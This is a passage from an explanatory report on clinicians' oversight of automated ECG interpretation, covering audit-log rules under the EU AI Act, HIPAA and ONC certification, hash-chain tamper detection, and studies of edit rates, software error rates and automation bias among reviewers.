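A common objection to oversight rules is that they guarantee an opportunity to review but not the quality of the review. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires the maker to state how accurate its software is, but nobody has to state how accurate a cardiologist is when the software's answer is already on the screen. A hospital could appoint a qualified cardiologist, provide training and an edit button, and still have half of the software's errors reach the final report. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many errors may get through.

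The duties on training, staffing and monitoring arguably fill part of the gap, because they give inspectors evidence to examine. It may be impossible to prove that a cardiologist was careless with one normal ECG, but a rota can show that the hospital never allowed enough time to read them all. Training records can show whether anyone explained which diagnoses the software often misses. Such evidence would also make it harder for a hospital to blame one clinician for a system that made careful reading impossible.

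These duties mostly concern the conditions for a good review, which don't guarantee one. The hospital has to monitor the AI system on the basis of the maker's instructions, but it doesn't have to measure how well its cardiologists oversee the system. A maker could add a test of the reviewers to the instructions, and Article 26 would oblige the hospital to follow it. But few makers would want their product to be more trouble to use than a competitor's.

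*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. For ECG software, a checklist might cover whether the clinician can override a reading and has attended a training course. An experiment could add recordings that the software had misread to a cardiologist's ordinary worklist and count how many errors the cardiologist corrected before signing. A hospital where cardiologists routinely confirm readings without looking at the recordings could pass the checklist but would almost certainly fail the experiment. Articles 14 and 26 don't specify which kind of evidence an authority should demand.

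## What an audit trail records and what it can prove

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who viewed, changed or signed each report, and what they changed. An inspector who suspected that cardiologists were signing ECGs unread would probably start with it. In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, her lawyers would use it to find out who knew about her long QT interval, and when.

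A version history is narrower than an audit trail because it keeps only the successive texts of the report. It shows that "inferior infarct" was changed to "prolonged QT interval", but not whether anyone opened the tracing in between. Provenance is information about where a statement came from, for example that the software wrote the first diagnosis and the cardiologist added the second. Performance monitoring measures how often a system errs over many patients. It can use data from audit trails, but one patient's trail can't show whether the software is generally accurate.

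HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017), from the American health department, describes audit logs as records of events and audit trails as drawing on the logs of applications, users and systems. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful for ECGs because the cart, the ECG archive and the hospital's main record system may each keep a log, and a full account of one patient's care may need all of them.

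### What to record

| Item | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Recording identifier | That the reading, edits and signature all concern the same ten seconds of the same patient |
| Software version and settings | Which program produced the reading |
| Raw output | Everything the program found, including results that the screen left out |
| What the screen or printout displayed | What the clinician could have seen |
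| Each opening of the tracing, with its length | Who had access to the waveform, and for how long |
| Each edit, with the old and new wording | What the clinician changed |
| Signature | Who approved the report, when, and whether singly or in a batch |
| Later corrections and alerts | Who changed the signed report, and whom the system notified |

The raw output and the display need separate entries because they can differ, as with AliveCor's symptomatic and asymptomatic modes. If the log kept the results for both modes but not which mode was chosen, nobody could later tell which reading the doctor saw. The version number matters most for products like AliveCor's, where the maker may retrain the models.

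A short log for the invented patient might look like this:

| Time | Device or account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 02:14:05 | Cart 7 | Recorded ECG 4417 |
| Mon 02:14:12 | ECG software, version 5.2 | Produced "inferior infarct"; corrected QT 440 ms |
| Mon 02:14:15 | Cart 7 | Printed the tracing with both results |
| Mon 09:36:40 | Cardiologist | Opened the tracing, with the software's reading displayed |
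| Mon 09:38:10 | Cardiologist | Deleted "inferior infarct" |
| Mon 09:39:00 | Cardiologist | Changed corrected QT to 510 ms; added "prolonged QT interval" |
| Mon 09:40:00 | Cardiologist | Signed version 1 as final; closed the tracing |
| Wed 15:02:30 | Cardiologist | Opened the tracing and version 1 |
| Wed 15:09:00 | Cardiologist | Added "old inferior infarct"; signed version 2 as corrected |

The log shows that the cardiologist had the tracing open for three minutes and 20 seconds before signing on Monday. It has no entry for the emergency doctor, who made the most important decisions that night, because that doctor read a paper printout at 02:20. It also doesn't show whether the cardiologist rang the ward about the long QT, because an ECG archive doesn't record phone calls. The only evidence of the emergency doctor's reading, or of any call, may be a note that somebody wrote at the time.

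The order for ondansetron, which can lengthen the QT interval, is in another log. Its time can be compared with the ECG's only if the two clocks agree. If the cart's clock ran ten minutes slow, an ECG stamped 02:14 would have been recorded at 02:24, and a drug order logged at 02:20 would have come before the ECG instead of after it.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A log is poor evidence if the hospital can quietly rewrite it. One protection is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the system calculates the code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

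h(n) = H(h(n−1), event n)

Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work through by hand, but a simpler function shows the principle. It multiplies the previous code by three, adds the time of the new entry as a number, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous code.

Suppose somebody at the hospital wants it to look as if the warning about the QT interval was on file before the emergency doctor prescribed ondansetron at 02:20. They change the time of the cardiologist's edit from 09:39 to 02:19.

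| Entry | Original time and code | Time and recalculated code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software produces its reading | 02:14, code 214 | 02:14, code 214 |
| 2. Cardiologist adds the long QT | 09:39, code 581 | 02:19, code 861 |
| 3. Cardiologist signs | 09:40, code 683 | 09:40, code 523 |

The original second code is 3 × 214 + 939 = 1,581, which leaves 581. With the false time, the calculation gives 861, so anyone who repeats it will see that the result doesn't match the stored 581. Replacing the stored code with 861 creates a mismatch in the third entry, where the calculation now gives 523 instead of 683.

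A forger with full control of the system could recalculate every code to the end, and the chain would show no sign of tampering. To prevent this, somebody outside the forger's control has to hold a copy of a later code. If the hospital sends the last code of each day to an independent company, the forger can't change the company's copy from 683 to 523.

The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the system recorded it. If a nurse enters the wrong patient's name, or a resident signs under a cardiologist's login, the chain protects the false entry as reliably as a true one. An event that never reached the log leaves no gap in the codes.

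### What American health-record rules require

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American law on the privacy of health records, has a standard on audit controls at 45 CFR 164.312(b). As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires "hardware, software, and/or procedural mechanisms that record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. Each user also needs a unique name or number. A related rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), requires hospitals to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports.

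The HIPAA standard doesn't list which events to record. A hospital could probably comply without logging the version of its ECG software or the wording a cardiologist deleted, because HIPAA's security rules are meant to protect patient data, not to check diagnoses.

The criteria for certified health-record systems go into more detail. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets them, and hospitals need certified technology to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Under ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), a certified system must:

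- record actions such as additions, changes, deletions, queries, printing and copying, with times from a synchronised clock;
- have logging switched on by default, and let only a limited set of users switch it off if anyone can;
- prevent its own software from changing or deleting log entries, and detect alterations made by other means, for example through the operating system;
- keep enough information to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart.

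ONC encourages hashing with a SHA-2 function, such as SHA-256, or something at least as strong, but it doesn't require a hash chain. A developer only has to attest that its product meets the criterion. The criteria apply only to certified products, which may not include a hospital's separate ECG archive.

In a dispute over an ECG, the audit log may not show which result a doctor opened or for how long. The log is allowed to identify data by category, and ONC considers it sufficient to record that a user opened the medication list, without naming the drug. By the same reasoning, a log might show that a ward doctor opened the patient's "test results" on Monday, but not whether that meant the ECG report or only a blood test. The underlying standard has a field for how long a user had access, which ONC at first included in the certification rules but later removed. A certified system can therefore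 log that a cardiologist opened a tracing without recording whether it stayed open for two seconds or two minutes.

ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) would have removed both the audit-log and the audit-report criteria. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, kept them, but ONC will reconsider its approach to privacy and security certification in future rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

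The same rule drops requirements on "source attributes", the background information about decision-support tools that certified systems had to make available to users. It also drops the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. A hospital's record system must still log who changed a report, but the certification rules will require less disclosure about the model that produced the first draft.

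### Why Part 11 rarely covers a patient's ECG

Makers sometimes advertise ECG archives as compliant with 21 CFR Part 11, FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures. Part 11 calls for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that don't obscure earlier entries. Hospitals would want the same for their ECGs, but that doesn't mean Part 11 governs every electronically signed report.

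Part 11 applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require people to keep and to certain records that they submit to the agency, as eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) explains. In its 2003 guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, FDA called the underlying requirements "predicate rules" and announced that it would interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly.

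In practice, whether Part 11 applies depends on which rule requires the record. A hospital keeps an ordinary patient's ECG report because Medicare's conditions for hospitals and state law require it, and because clinicians need it to care for the patient. None of these is an FDA record requirement, so Part 11 does not apply, even if the software that drafted the report is an FDA-regulated device.

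If the maker of that software receives a complaint about a missed infarct, Part 11 can apply to the maker's electronic complaint file, because FDA requires device makers to keep such files. It still doesn't apply to the hospital's original report. Part 11 can also apply when a drug company records ECGs in a trial to see whether a new drug lengthens the QT interval, and submits the results to FDA. Even then, according to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), FDA doesn't intend to assess whether the hospital record systems that supplied the data comply with Part 11. The company running the trial remains responsible for the quality and integrity of what it submits.

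A claim of Part 11 compliance may still indicate useful features, particularly for a hospital that takes part in drug trials. But the claim describes what the product can do, and the hospital could have switched some of those features off.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, due to apply to medical devices from August 2028, also requires makers to design high-risk systems that can log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help identify risks and significant changes to the system, and help the maker and the hospital monitor it.

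Article 12 of the AI Act lists the minimum log entries for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. It has no such list for diagnostic software. An ECG program might therefore comply by logging its version, inputs, outputs and faults, while the cardiologist's review takes place in a separate archive that the Act does not cover.

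Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the hospital. Other laws may require longer. If none does, a patient who starts a claim two years after a missed infarct may find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the log. Under American certification, ONC similarly allows an organisation to purge its logs once the legal retention period has passed.

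### A common log for medical AI

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, proposed MedLog, a standard format for recording each run of an AI model. They argue that ordinary health-record logs show what people do in the record system but not the use of AI models. They based MedLog on syslog, the format that lets very different computers report events in the same way.

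A MedLog record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts such as confidence scores, the outputs that people see, the outcome, and user feedback. The system sends the first message when the model starts, so a run that fails still leaves a record. Later messages add what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. For an ECG, such a record would cover most of what an investigator needs to know about the software, and the outcome field could hold the hospital audit log's traces of the cardiologist's review.

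Noori and colleagues have since tested the format in four pilots, none of which involved diagnostic ECGs. The most relevant took place in an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model predicted circulatory and respiratory failure. The log showed that the model's risk estimate fell when laboratory results were old. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the estimate averaged 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have mistaken the falling score for a sign that the patient was improving. Earlier tests on stored data had suggested that old results had only a minor effect on the estimate.

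This is a good argument for logging the inputs and outputs of every run, because no review of a single patient would have revealed the pattern. But the Bern pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, more than 1,000 per patient, so Noori and colleagues allow hospitals to keep full records during pilots and only samples later. Sampling works well for monitoring performance, but it provides poor legal evidence because the record of the one ECG in dispute will probably not be in the sample.

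MedLog can also store references to data instead of copies. This protects privacy and saves space, but a reference is useless if the hospital has deleted or overwritten the data. MedLog's designers expect it to remain separate from the legal medical record.

### What the log can prove about the clinician

Courts have recognised that audit trails can be relevant to how a hospital treated a patient. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail for a patient's post-operative care because it was reasonably likely to lead to information about that care. To reconstruct what a clinician saw, a court would need to know what the screen displayed as well as when the clinician opened the ECG. The display may be hard to establish if the hospital has since updated its viewing program.

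Logs are fairly good evidence of access and timing. They are good evidence of authorship as long as staff don't share accounts, because a log records which account was used, not who used it. They can also provide strong evidence that a review did not take place. If a cardiologist's account signed 60 reports within a minute without opening any of the tracings, the cardiologist would need a convincing explanation, such as having read the ECGs on paper or having used a worklist that displayed each tracing without logging it as opened.

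Hripcsak and colleagues (2011) examined a New York hospital's logs and found that no one but the writer had opened 38 percent of nurses' notes or 16 percent of senior doctors' notes. The logs could not show how carefully anyone read the rest.

A record that a tracing was opened proves little about whether anyone read it attentively. A cardiologist can leave an ECG on the screen for four minutes while talking on the phone, and an experienced reader may need only ten seconds for a normal one. Requiring a minimum viewing time would catch the most blatant cases, but clinicians would also learn to leave the window open until the time had passed.

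Clicks are also an ambiguous sign of a clinician's attention. In MedLog's pilot at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, the system classed an alert about a tetanus patient as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the most severely ill patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that staff may have been tired of alerts, unsure how to interpret them, or already aware that the patient was getting worse. If they were already aware, an "ignored" alert would be a sign of close attention to the patient.

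Even a record of the reader's eye movements would not prove that the reader noticed what was on the screen. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to search them for lung nodules. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

The best evidence of attention in an ordinary log is an edit that depends on the waveform, just as it is with handwritten corrections to a printout. The hypothetical cardiologist's change of the corrected QT from 440 to 510 milliseconds is one example. If the cardiologist signs without changing anything, the log contains no such evidence.

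## How often clinicians change the software's reading

Physicians who sign ECG reports often leave the software's text unchanged. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared the first and final versions of 159,630 reports from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, recorded between 2011 and 2023. GE's 12SL program wrote the first versions, and the 104 physicians who signed the reports changed 49,889 of them, or 31.3 percent.

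The 31.3 percent figure is an edit rate (the share of the program's readings that clinicians changed), not an error rate (the share that were wrong). Chiu and colleagues had no independent correct answer for any of the ECGs, so they could not say which edits were improvements. In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, the cardiologist was right to add the long QT interval but wrong to delete the infarct.

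A bigger problem with judging reviewers by their edits is that edits don't show which errors they missed. Suppose two hospitals each change 18 of every 100 readings, and every change corrects a real error. If the software got 20 of every 100 readings wrong at the first hospital and 40 at the second, the first signs two wrong reports per 100 and the second signs 22.

### Which reports the Cedars-Sinai study counted

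Any difference in the text counted as a change. The physicians typed their corrections as free text, so merely rewording a line counted the same as deleting a finding of infarction.

The hospital recorded 769,088 resting ECGs in those 13 years. Chiu and colleagues excluded reports that no physician had reviewed and reports by physicians who changed more than 95 percent of what they read. Because a few physicians did most of the reading, the researchers kept only a random 10,000 ECGs from each of the eight busiest. The 609,458 ECGs outside the sample therefore include a great many that a physician had read and signed, so that number is not a count of unread ECGs.

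These choices also mean that 31.3 percent is not quite the hospital's own edit rate. Leaving out the heaviest editors lowered the figure. Capping the eight busiest readers gave the other 96 physicians half of the sample, far more than their share of the work, and could have moved the figure either way.

### What physicians added and deleted

Physicians most often added the diagnoses "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 reports), "electronic ventricular pacemaker" (1,826) and "sinus rhythm" (1,619). They most often deleted "inferior infarct" (1,925), "anterior infarct" (1,371) and "sinus rhythm" (1,245).

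According to the paper's abstract, physicians removed "inferior infarct" from 32.0 percent of the automated reports that contained it, and "anterior infarct" from 44.6 percent. The paper's counts show that these percentages cover only the 49,889 reports that physicians changed. For example, 25,363 automated readings contained "sinus rhythm" and 24,526 did not, which adds up to 49,889. The calculation therefore leaves out any infarct diagnosis in a report that a physician accepted unchanged. If there were any, the deletion rates across all reports are lower.

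Physicians deleted terms related to infarcts and poor blood supply 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. The *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* suggests that makers set broad criteria for dangerous conditions because they are afraid of missing one, which is one likely reason for the imbalance. Its Japanese task force gives the example of a healthy man of 37 whose employment check-up produced the line "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall".

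Clinicians have been correcting the software's readings of pacemaker ECGs for at least 20 years. In a study that NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) described in a press release, cardiologists revised the rhythm statement for 258 of 343 patients with pacemakers, about three quarters, compared with 7.8 percent for other patients. The program often failed to detect the electrical pulses from modern pacemakers, which are very small and brief. The hospital said the manufacturer was redesigning both hardware and software to fix this. In the much newer Cedars-Sinai sample, physicians added pacemaker terms 2,195 times. In the reports they changed, they also deleted 58.2 percent of the pacemaker terms that the program had printed.

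Edit rates varied little with time of day or care setting. Chiu and colleagues report that edits were more frequent outside working hours, but their counts give rates of 32.0 percent outside working hours and 30.4 percent during them. The difference is statistically significant only because the sample is so large. Edit rates were also about the same on general wards as in intensive care.

Differences between physicians were larger. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent of readings, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5 percent, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4 percent. Chiu and colleagues suggest that experience may bring closer scrutiny or more confidence in overruling the program. This fits the rise from the first group to the second, but not the lower rate among the most experienced physicians. Eight physicians accounted for half of the sample, so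 one who read 10,000 ECGs and habitually changed the readings could shift a whole group's figure.

### Why the edit rate fell

The edit rate fell from 42.2 percent in 2011–12 to 18.4 percent in 2023. Chiu and colleagues think improvements in GE's program may explain the drop, since later versions had lower edit rates. Their yearly counts make it doubtful that these improvements explain all of it.

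| Period | ECGs in the sample | Reports changed | Read by version 22 | Read by version 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | almost none | none |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 44% | none |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 88% | none |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 72% | none |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 2% | 98% |

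The share of readings that physicians changed fell most sharply between 2015–16 and 2019–20. Version 22 read most of the ECGs throughout that period, and version 23 arrived only at the end. Even if physicians had changed none of version 23's readings in 2019–20, they would have changed only 25 percent of those from older versions, about half the rate of four years earlier. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something other than a new version of the program.

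The edit rate may have fallen because the physicians or their habits changed. Chiu and colleagues could not adjust for staff turnover or for changes in hospital practice, and in a period with only 9,600 ECGs, the departure of one physician who edited often would affect the rate a lot. The hospital might have discouraged cosmetic rewording. Physicians might also have become more willing to accept whatever the program printed, in which case more errors would have reached the final reports while the edit rate made the software look better. The better software of 2023 probably accounts for some of the later decline. But a falling edit rate can mean that the program makes fewer mistakes or that physicians correct fewer of them, so a hospital that used it as proof of quality would be taking a risk.

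### How often the software is wrong

To measure the software's errors, someone has to decide the correct reading without seeing the software's answer. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) did this for 526 adults in Poland who had reported heart or circulation complaints, in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. Specially trained medical students read each ECG first, and two cardiologists then verified the interpretations without seeing the output of the machine, a Cardioexpress SL12 from Spacelabs Healthcare.

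In their full results, Kraik and colleagues report that the machine misread 208 ECGs, or 39.5 percent, and they classify the type of error in 193 of these. They don't explain what happened to the other 15. The abstract gives the error rate as about 39 percent but then refers to "the misinterpreted 193 ECG cases", which would be only 36.7 percent of the 526 patients. The correct and incorrect readings also add up to 527, one more than the number of patients.

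Of those 193 ECGs, the machine missed an abnormality in 112 and wrongly reported one in 111; some ECGs had both errors. In a 70-year-old woman, for example, it missed atrial fibrillation and reported two kinds of heart block instead. The error rate was 46.4 percent in patients aged 60 or over and 31.7 percent in younger patients.

The abstract also gives a figure of 22.3 percent for unrecognised ischaemia (signs of poor blood supply to the heart muscle). This is the share of classified misreadings that involved a missed sign of ischaemia, 43 of 193. Those 43 are about 8 percent of all the patients. The share of ischaemia cases that the machine missed can't be calculated from the paper, because it does not report how many patients had such signs in total.

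Readers who could not see the software's answer found more missed signs of ischaemia or old infarcts (43) than false ones (31), whereas the Cedars-Sinai physicians, who could see it, deleted such diagnoses more than eight times as often as they added them. This contrast may mean nothing, because the programs, patients and definitions all differed. But it is also what one would expect if deleting a printed diagnosis is easier than noticing one the software omitted. Experiments with deliberately wrong readings can test that explanation much better than edit counts can.

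The Japanese task force reported a far lower error rate in 2021. One of its members reviewed 50,000 consecutive over-read ECGs from medical check-ups and judged the automated diagnosis inappropriate in 1,108, or 2.2 percent. The most common error was an infarct that wasn't there (29.3 percent of the 1,108). This rate is hard to compare with the Polish 39.5 percent because the people were very different. Most people at a check-up have a normal ECG, which is the easiest kind to read, whereas the Polish patients had complaints. The Polish readers also counted errors as minor as a misjudged electrical axis. The Japanese review started from ordinary over-reads, so it may have missed errors that the over-readers missed.

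The type of error also differed between patient groups. At the check-ups, only 54 of the 1,108 errors involved atrial fibrillation, and most of those were false alarms. The software missed atrial fibrillation in 51 of 272 consecutive misread ECGs from a cardiology clinic. A 71-year-old man had obvious atrial fibrillation at a local check-up, but the software read it as mild heart block with an irregular sinus rhythm, and he was told to come back in a year.

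The NewYork-Presbyterian study has a subtler version of the same weakness. A second cardiologist reviewed every case in which the first disagreed with the computer, and their consensus became the correct answer, but no one rechecked the cases in which the first agreed. Any computer error the first cardiologist missed therefore counted as a correct reading, so the overall revision rate of 13.2 percent for rhythm statements is probably a little lower than the true error rate.

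### Errors removed and errors left

None of these studies measured how many errors remained after a clinician had signed. Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues (2021) came closest in *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*. They took 500 random ECGs from the Mayo Clinic and collected three readings of each: one from GE's 12SL program, one from a deep-learning model they had trained on the clinic's archive, and the final reading a cardiologist had signed at the time. Three heart-rhythm specialists rated each reading without knowing its source, as "ideal" if it needed no change, "acceptable" if it needed only a minor one, and "unacceptable" if it contained an error requiring revision.

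With three specialists and 500 ECGs, each source received 1,500 ratings.

| Source of the reading | Ideal | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE's program | 958 (63.9%) | 340 (22.7%) | 202 (13.5%) |
| Deep-learning model | 1,058 (70.5%) | 319 (21.3%) | 123 (8.2%) |
| Signed by a cardiologist | 1,118 (74.5%) | 292 (19.5%) | 90 (6.0%) |

The signed readings drew 90 unacceptable ratings, 55 percent fewer than the program's 202. The difference of 112 is a net figure, because cardiologists may have added errors as well as removed them. If 20 of the 90 were new errors, for example, they removed 132 of the program's errors and left 70. The over-read clearly made the reports better, but Kashou and colleagues suspect that some of the 90 were software errors that busy or tired cardiologists had let through.

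The real number of errors left may be higher because the specialists never saw the 205 ECGs, out of 500, for which all three sources gave identical readings. The researchers scored these readings as ideal. Most probably were, but the cardiologists had started from the GE program's text, and the model had been trained on readings that the clinic's cardiologists had signed, so the same mistake could easily appear in all three. Any shared mistake would add equally to all three totals, so the gap of 112 would stay the same but be a smaller share of the errors.

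Some of the 90 may not have been errors, because the signing cardiologists had the patient's clinical information and the specialists saw only the tracing. The specialists also disagreed with one another: one called 2.8 percent of the signed readings unacceptable and another 10.6 percent. Their agreement on the signed readings scored 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. All three ranked the sources in the same order, and each found fewer unacceptable readings after a cardiologist had signed, though the reduction ranged from 36 to 70 percent. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact figure of 6.0 percent is uncertain.

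The ratings also help interpret the Cedars-Sinai edit rate of 31.3 percent. Of the 542 ratings in which a specialist wanted to change the GE program's reading, 340 were for minor changes and 202 for real errors. If edits at Cedars-Sinai divided in the same way, about 12 percent of the reports there had a real error corrected and about 20 percent had a minor change. This is a rough estimate because it applies one hospital's results to another, but it is probably a better guide to the program's mistakes than the overall edit rate.

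Without human review, the deep-learning model achieved about 70 percent of the cardiologists' improvement over the older program. The difference between the model and the cardiologists was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. (The Mayo Clinic and several of the researchers had potential financial interests in AI for ECGs.) Kashou and colleagues did not test cardiologists over-reading the model instead of the older program. If cardiologists removed the same share of the model's errors as they did of the older program's, about 55 of 1,500 ratings would still be unacceptable. They might remove a smaller share, because the model may make some errors that cardiologists would also miss.

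The model in that comparison is now old, and no newer study appears to have compared all three kinds of reading. The closest recent work is *Beyond Machine Interpretation* (Kwak, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used more than two million ECGs with both a machine reading and an expert over-read. Models trained on the over-reads consistently outperformed models trained on the machine readings, especially for rare but important conditions. This suggests that cardiologists' edits add information and don't just change the wording. It is weaker evidence that the edited readings are correct, because a model's output can match a cardiologist's reading and still be wrong.

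## Whether reviewers catch the software's errors

A reviewer can make an error of commission by accepting a wrong reading, or an error of omission by missing something the software didn't mention. A single misreading by the software can lead to both. In the invented case, a doctor who trusted the printed QT interval would have accepted a wrong number and missed a dangerous condition.

A reviewer who misses a software error might have made the same mistake without the software. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which the median accuracy of ECG reading was 42 percent for medical students and 74.9 percent for cardiologists. It also cites a study in which many cardiologists failed to recognise a long QT interval. To separate automation bias from lack of skill, an experiment has to compare readings of the same ECGs with and without the software's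 answer.

### Experiments with older programs

Hillson and colleagues (1995) gave 40 primary-care physicians ten written cases, each with an ECG, and let some of them see the computer's report. Those who saw it agreed with it more often, including when it was wrong.

In a randomised crossover experiment, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 residents read 23 ECGs, some with the computer's reading and some without, and counted how many findings the residents got right.

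| Computer's reading | Residents' accuracy without it | Residents' accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The fall from 56.7 to 48.3 percent was not statistically significant, but residents reached the software's wrong conclusion much more often when they could see its reading (67.7 percent of the time) than when they couldn't (34.6 percent). About half of their agreement with the wrong readings would therefore probably have happened anyway, and a remedy for automation bias would not prevent that half.

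On average, these residents were still more accurate with the computer's readings. A correct reading raised their accuracy by 15 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.4, so the readings would help overall as long as more than about 36 percent of them were correct. This supports printing the readings, but gives little support for relying on clinicians to catch the computer's errors, since seeing a wrong reading made the residents more likely to accept it.

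Computer readings also save time, cutting cardiologists' reading time by 28 percent in a study by Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997). This matters to a department with hundreds of tracings a day, and any remedy that hides the computer's reading until the cardiologist has finished could lose that saving.

In an experiment with a single ECG, a false computer reading affected the treatment residents recommended but made no significant difference to how they interpreted the ECG, so the final report would not show the harm. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, briefly described a patient to 105 residents at teaching conferences. Each resident then took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a false computer reading of acute ischaemia and others had no reading. Thirty percent of residents who saw the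 false reading recommended revascularisation (a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart), compared with 10 percent of the others. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, the figures were 54 and 25 percent.

The printed line may have made residents more confident in a diagnosis they would have reached anyway. Two doctors could sign identical reports but treat the patient differently because only one had seen the software's opinion. A hospital that checked only the signed text would miss the difference. The result comes from one tracing, though, and the 54 percent figure barely reached statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

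### Thirty fellows and 9,000 readings

The largest ECG experiment took place at a university hospital in Brno. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues recruited 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. The researchers removed the machines' printed diagnoses and supplied their own suggestions. The fellows saw no suggestion in one phase, a single suggestion in another, and four suggestions in the last. The researchers made half of the single suggestions wrong on purpose and always included a correct diagnosis among the four.

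Cardiology fellows accepted 89.6 percent of correct suggestions and 30.7 percent of wrong ones. Fellows in other specialties accepted 87.5 percent of correct suggestions and 42.3 percent of wrong ones. The cardiology fellows did better, as one would expect, but with only 15 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

Novotny and colleagues also calculated odds ratios comparing each condition with having a wrong suggestion. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The ratio was 1.40 for no suggestion, 4.43 for four suggestions and 10.87 for a correct one. A fellow who would get half of the ECGs right unaided would get about 42 percent right with wrong suggestions, 76 percent with four suggestions and 89 percent with correct ones. Correct suggestions helped much more than wrong ones hurt, as they did with Tsai's residents.

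*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018), apparently using the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy by 43.2 percent among cardiology fellows and 59.0 percent among the others. These figures look much worse, but they probably compare a wrong diagnosis with a correct one. The odds ratios imply a gap of about that size between the two (89 minus 42 is 47), and a much smaller gap between a wrong diagnosis and none. If so, most of the reduction is because the fellows didn't have a correct diagnosis to help them, and only a small part is harm from the wrong one.

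The fellows' confidence was also only weakly correlated with their accuracy, at about 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Bond and colleagues found that the correlation was weaker still when the software gave a wrong diagnosis. Cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even when they made dangerous mistakes. The researchers tried to predict which readings were correct from the fellows' confidence, age, experience and specialty, but their best model was right 64.67 percent of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

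The fellows had no patient histories and no time limit, and their mistakes couldn't harm anyone, so their error rates can't be applied directly to a hospital. A Swedish study of primary care, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, gives a more realistic picture of one kind of error. The software had reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 patients and was wrong in 89. The physicians left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they didn't need.

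Doctors therefore left about 40 percent of these false alarms uncorrected after review, close to the 42.3 percent of wrong suggestions that non-cardiology fellows accepted in Brno. The similarity may be a coincidence. The Swedish figures cover one program and come from patient records, which may not mention every correction. They also include only false alarms, so they don't measure how often doctors overlooked atrial fibrillation that the software had missed.

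### Missed findings and experienced readers

The evidence on omissions is better in mammography. In July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published an experiment with ten readers and 60 mammograms, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers first read the cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

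On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently. But on healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of cases with its help, up from 21 percent alone. A mark gives readers a specific place to check and dismiss, but nothing prompts them to check an unmarked image.

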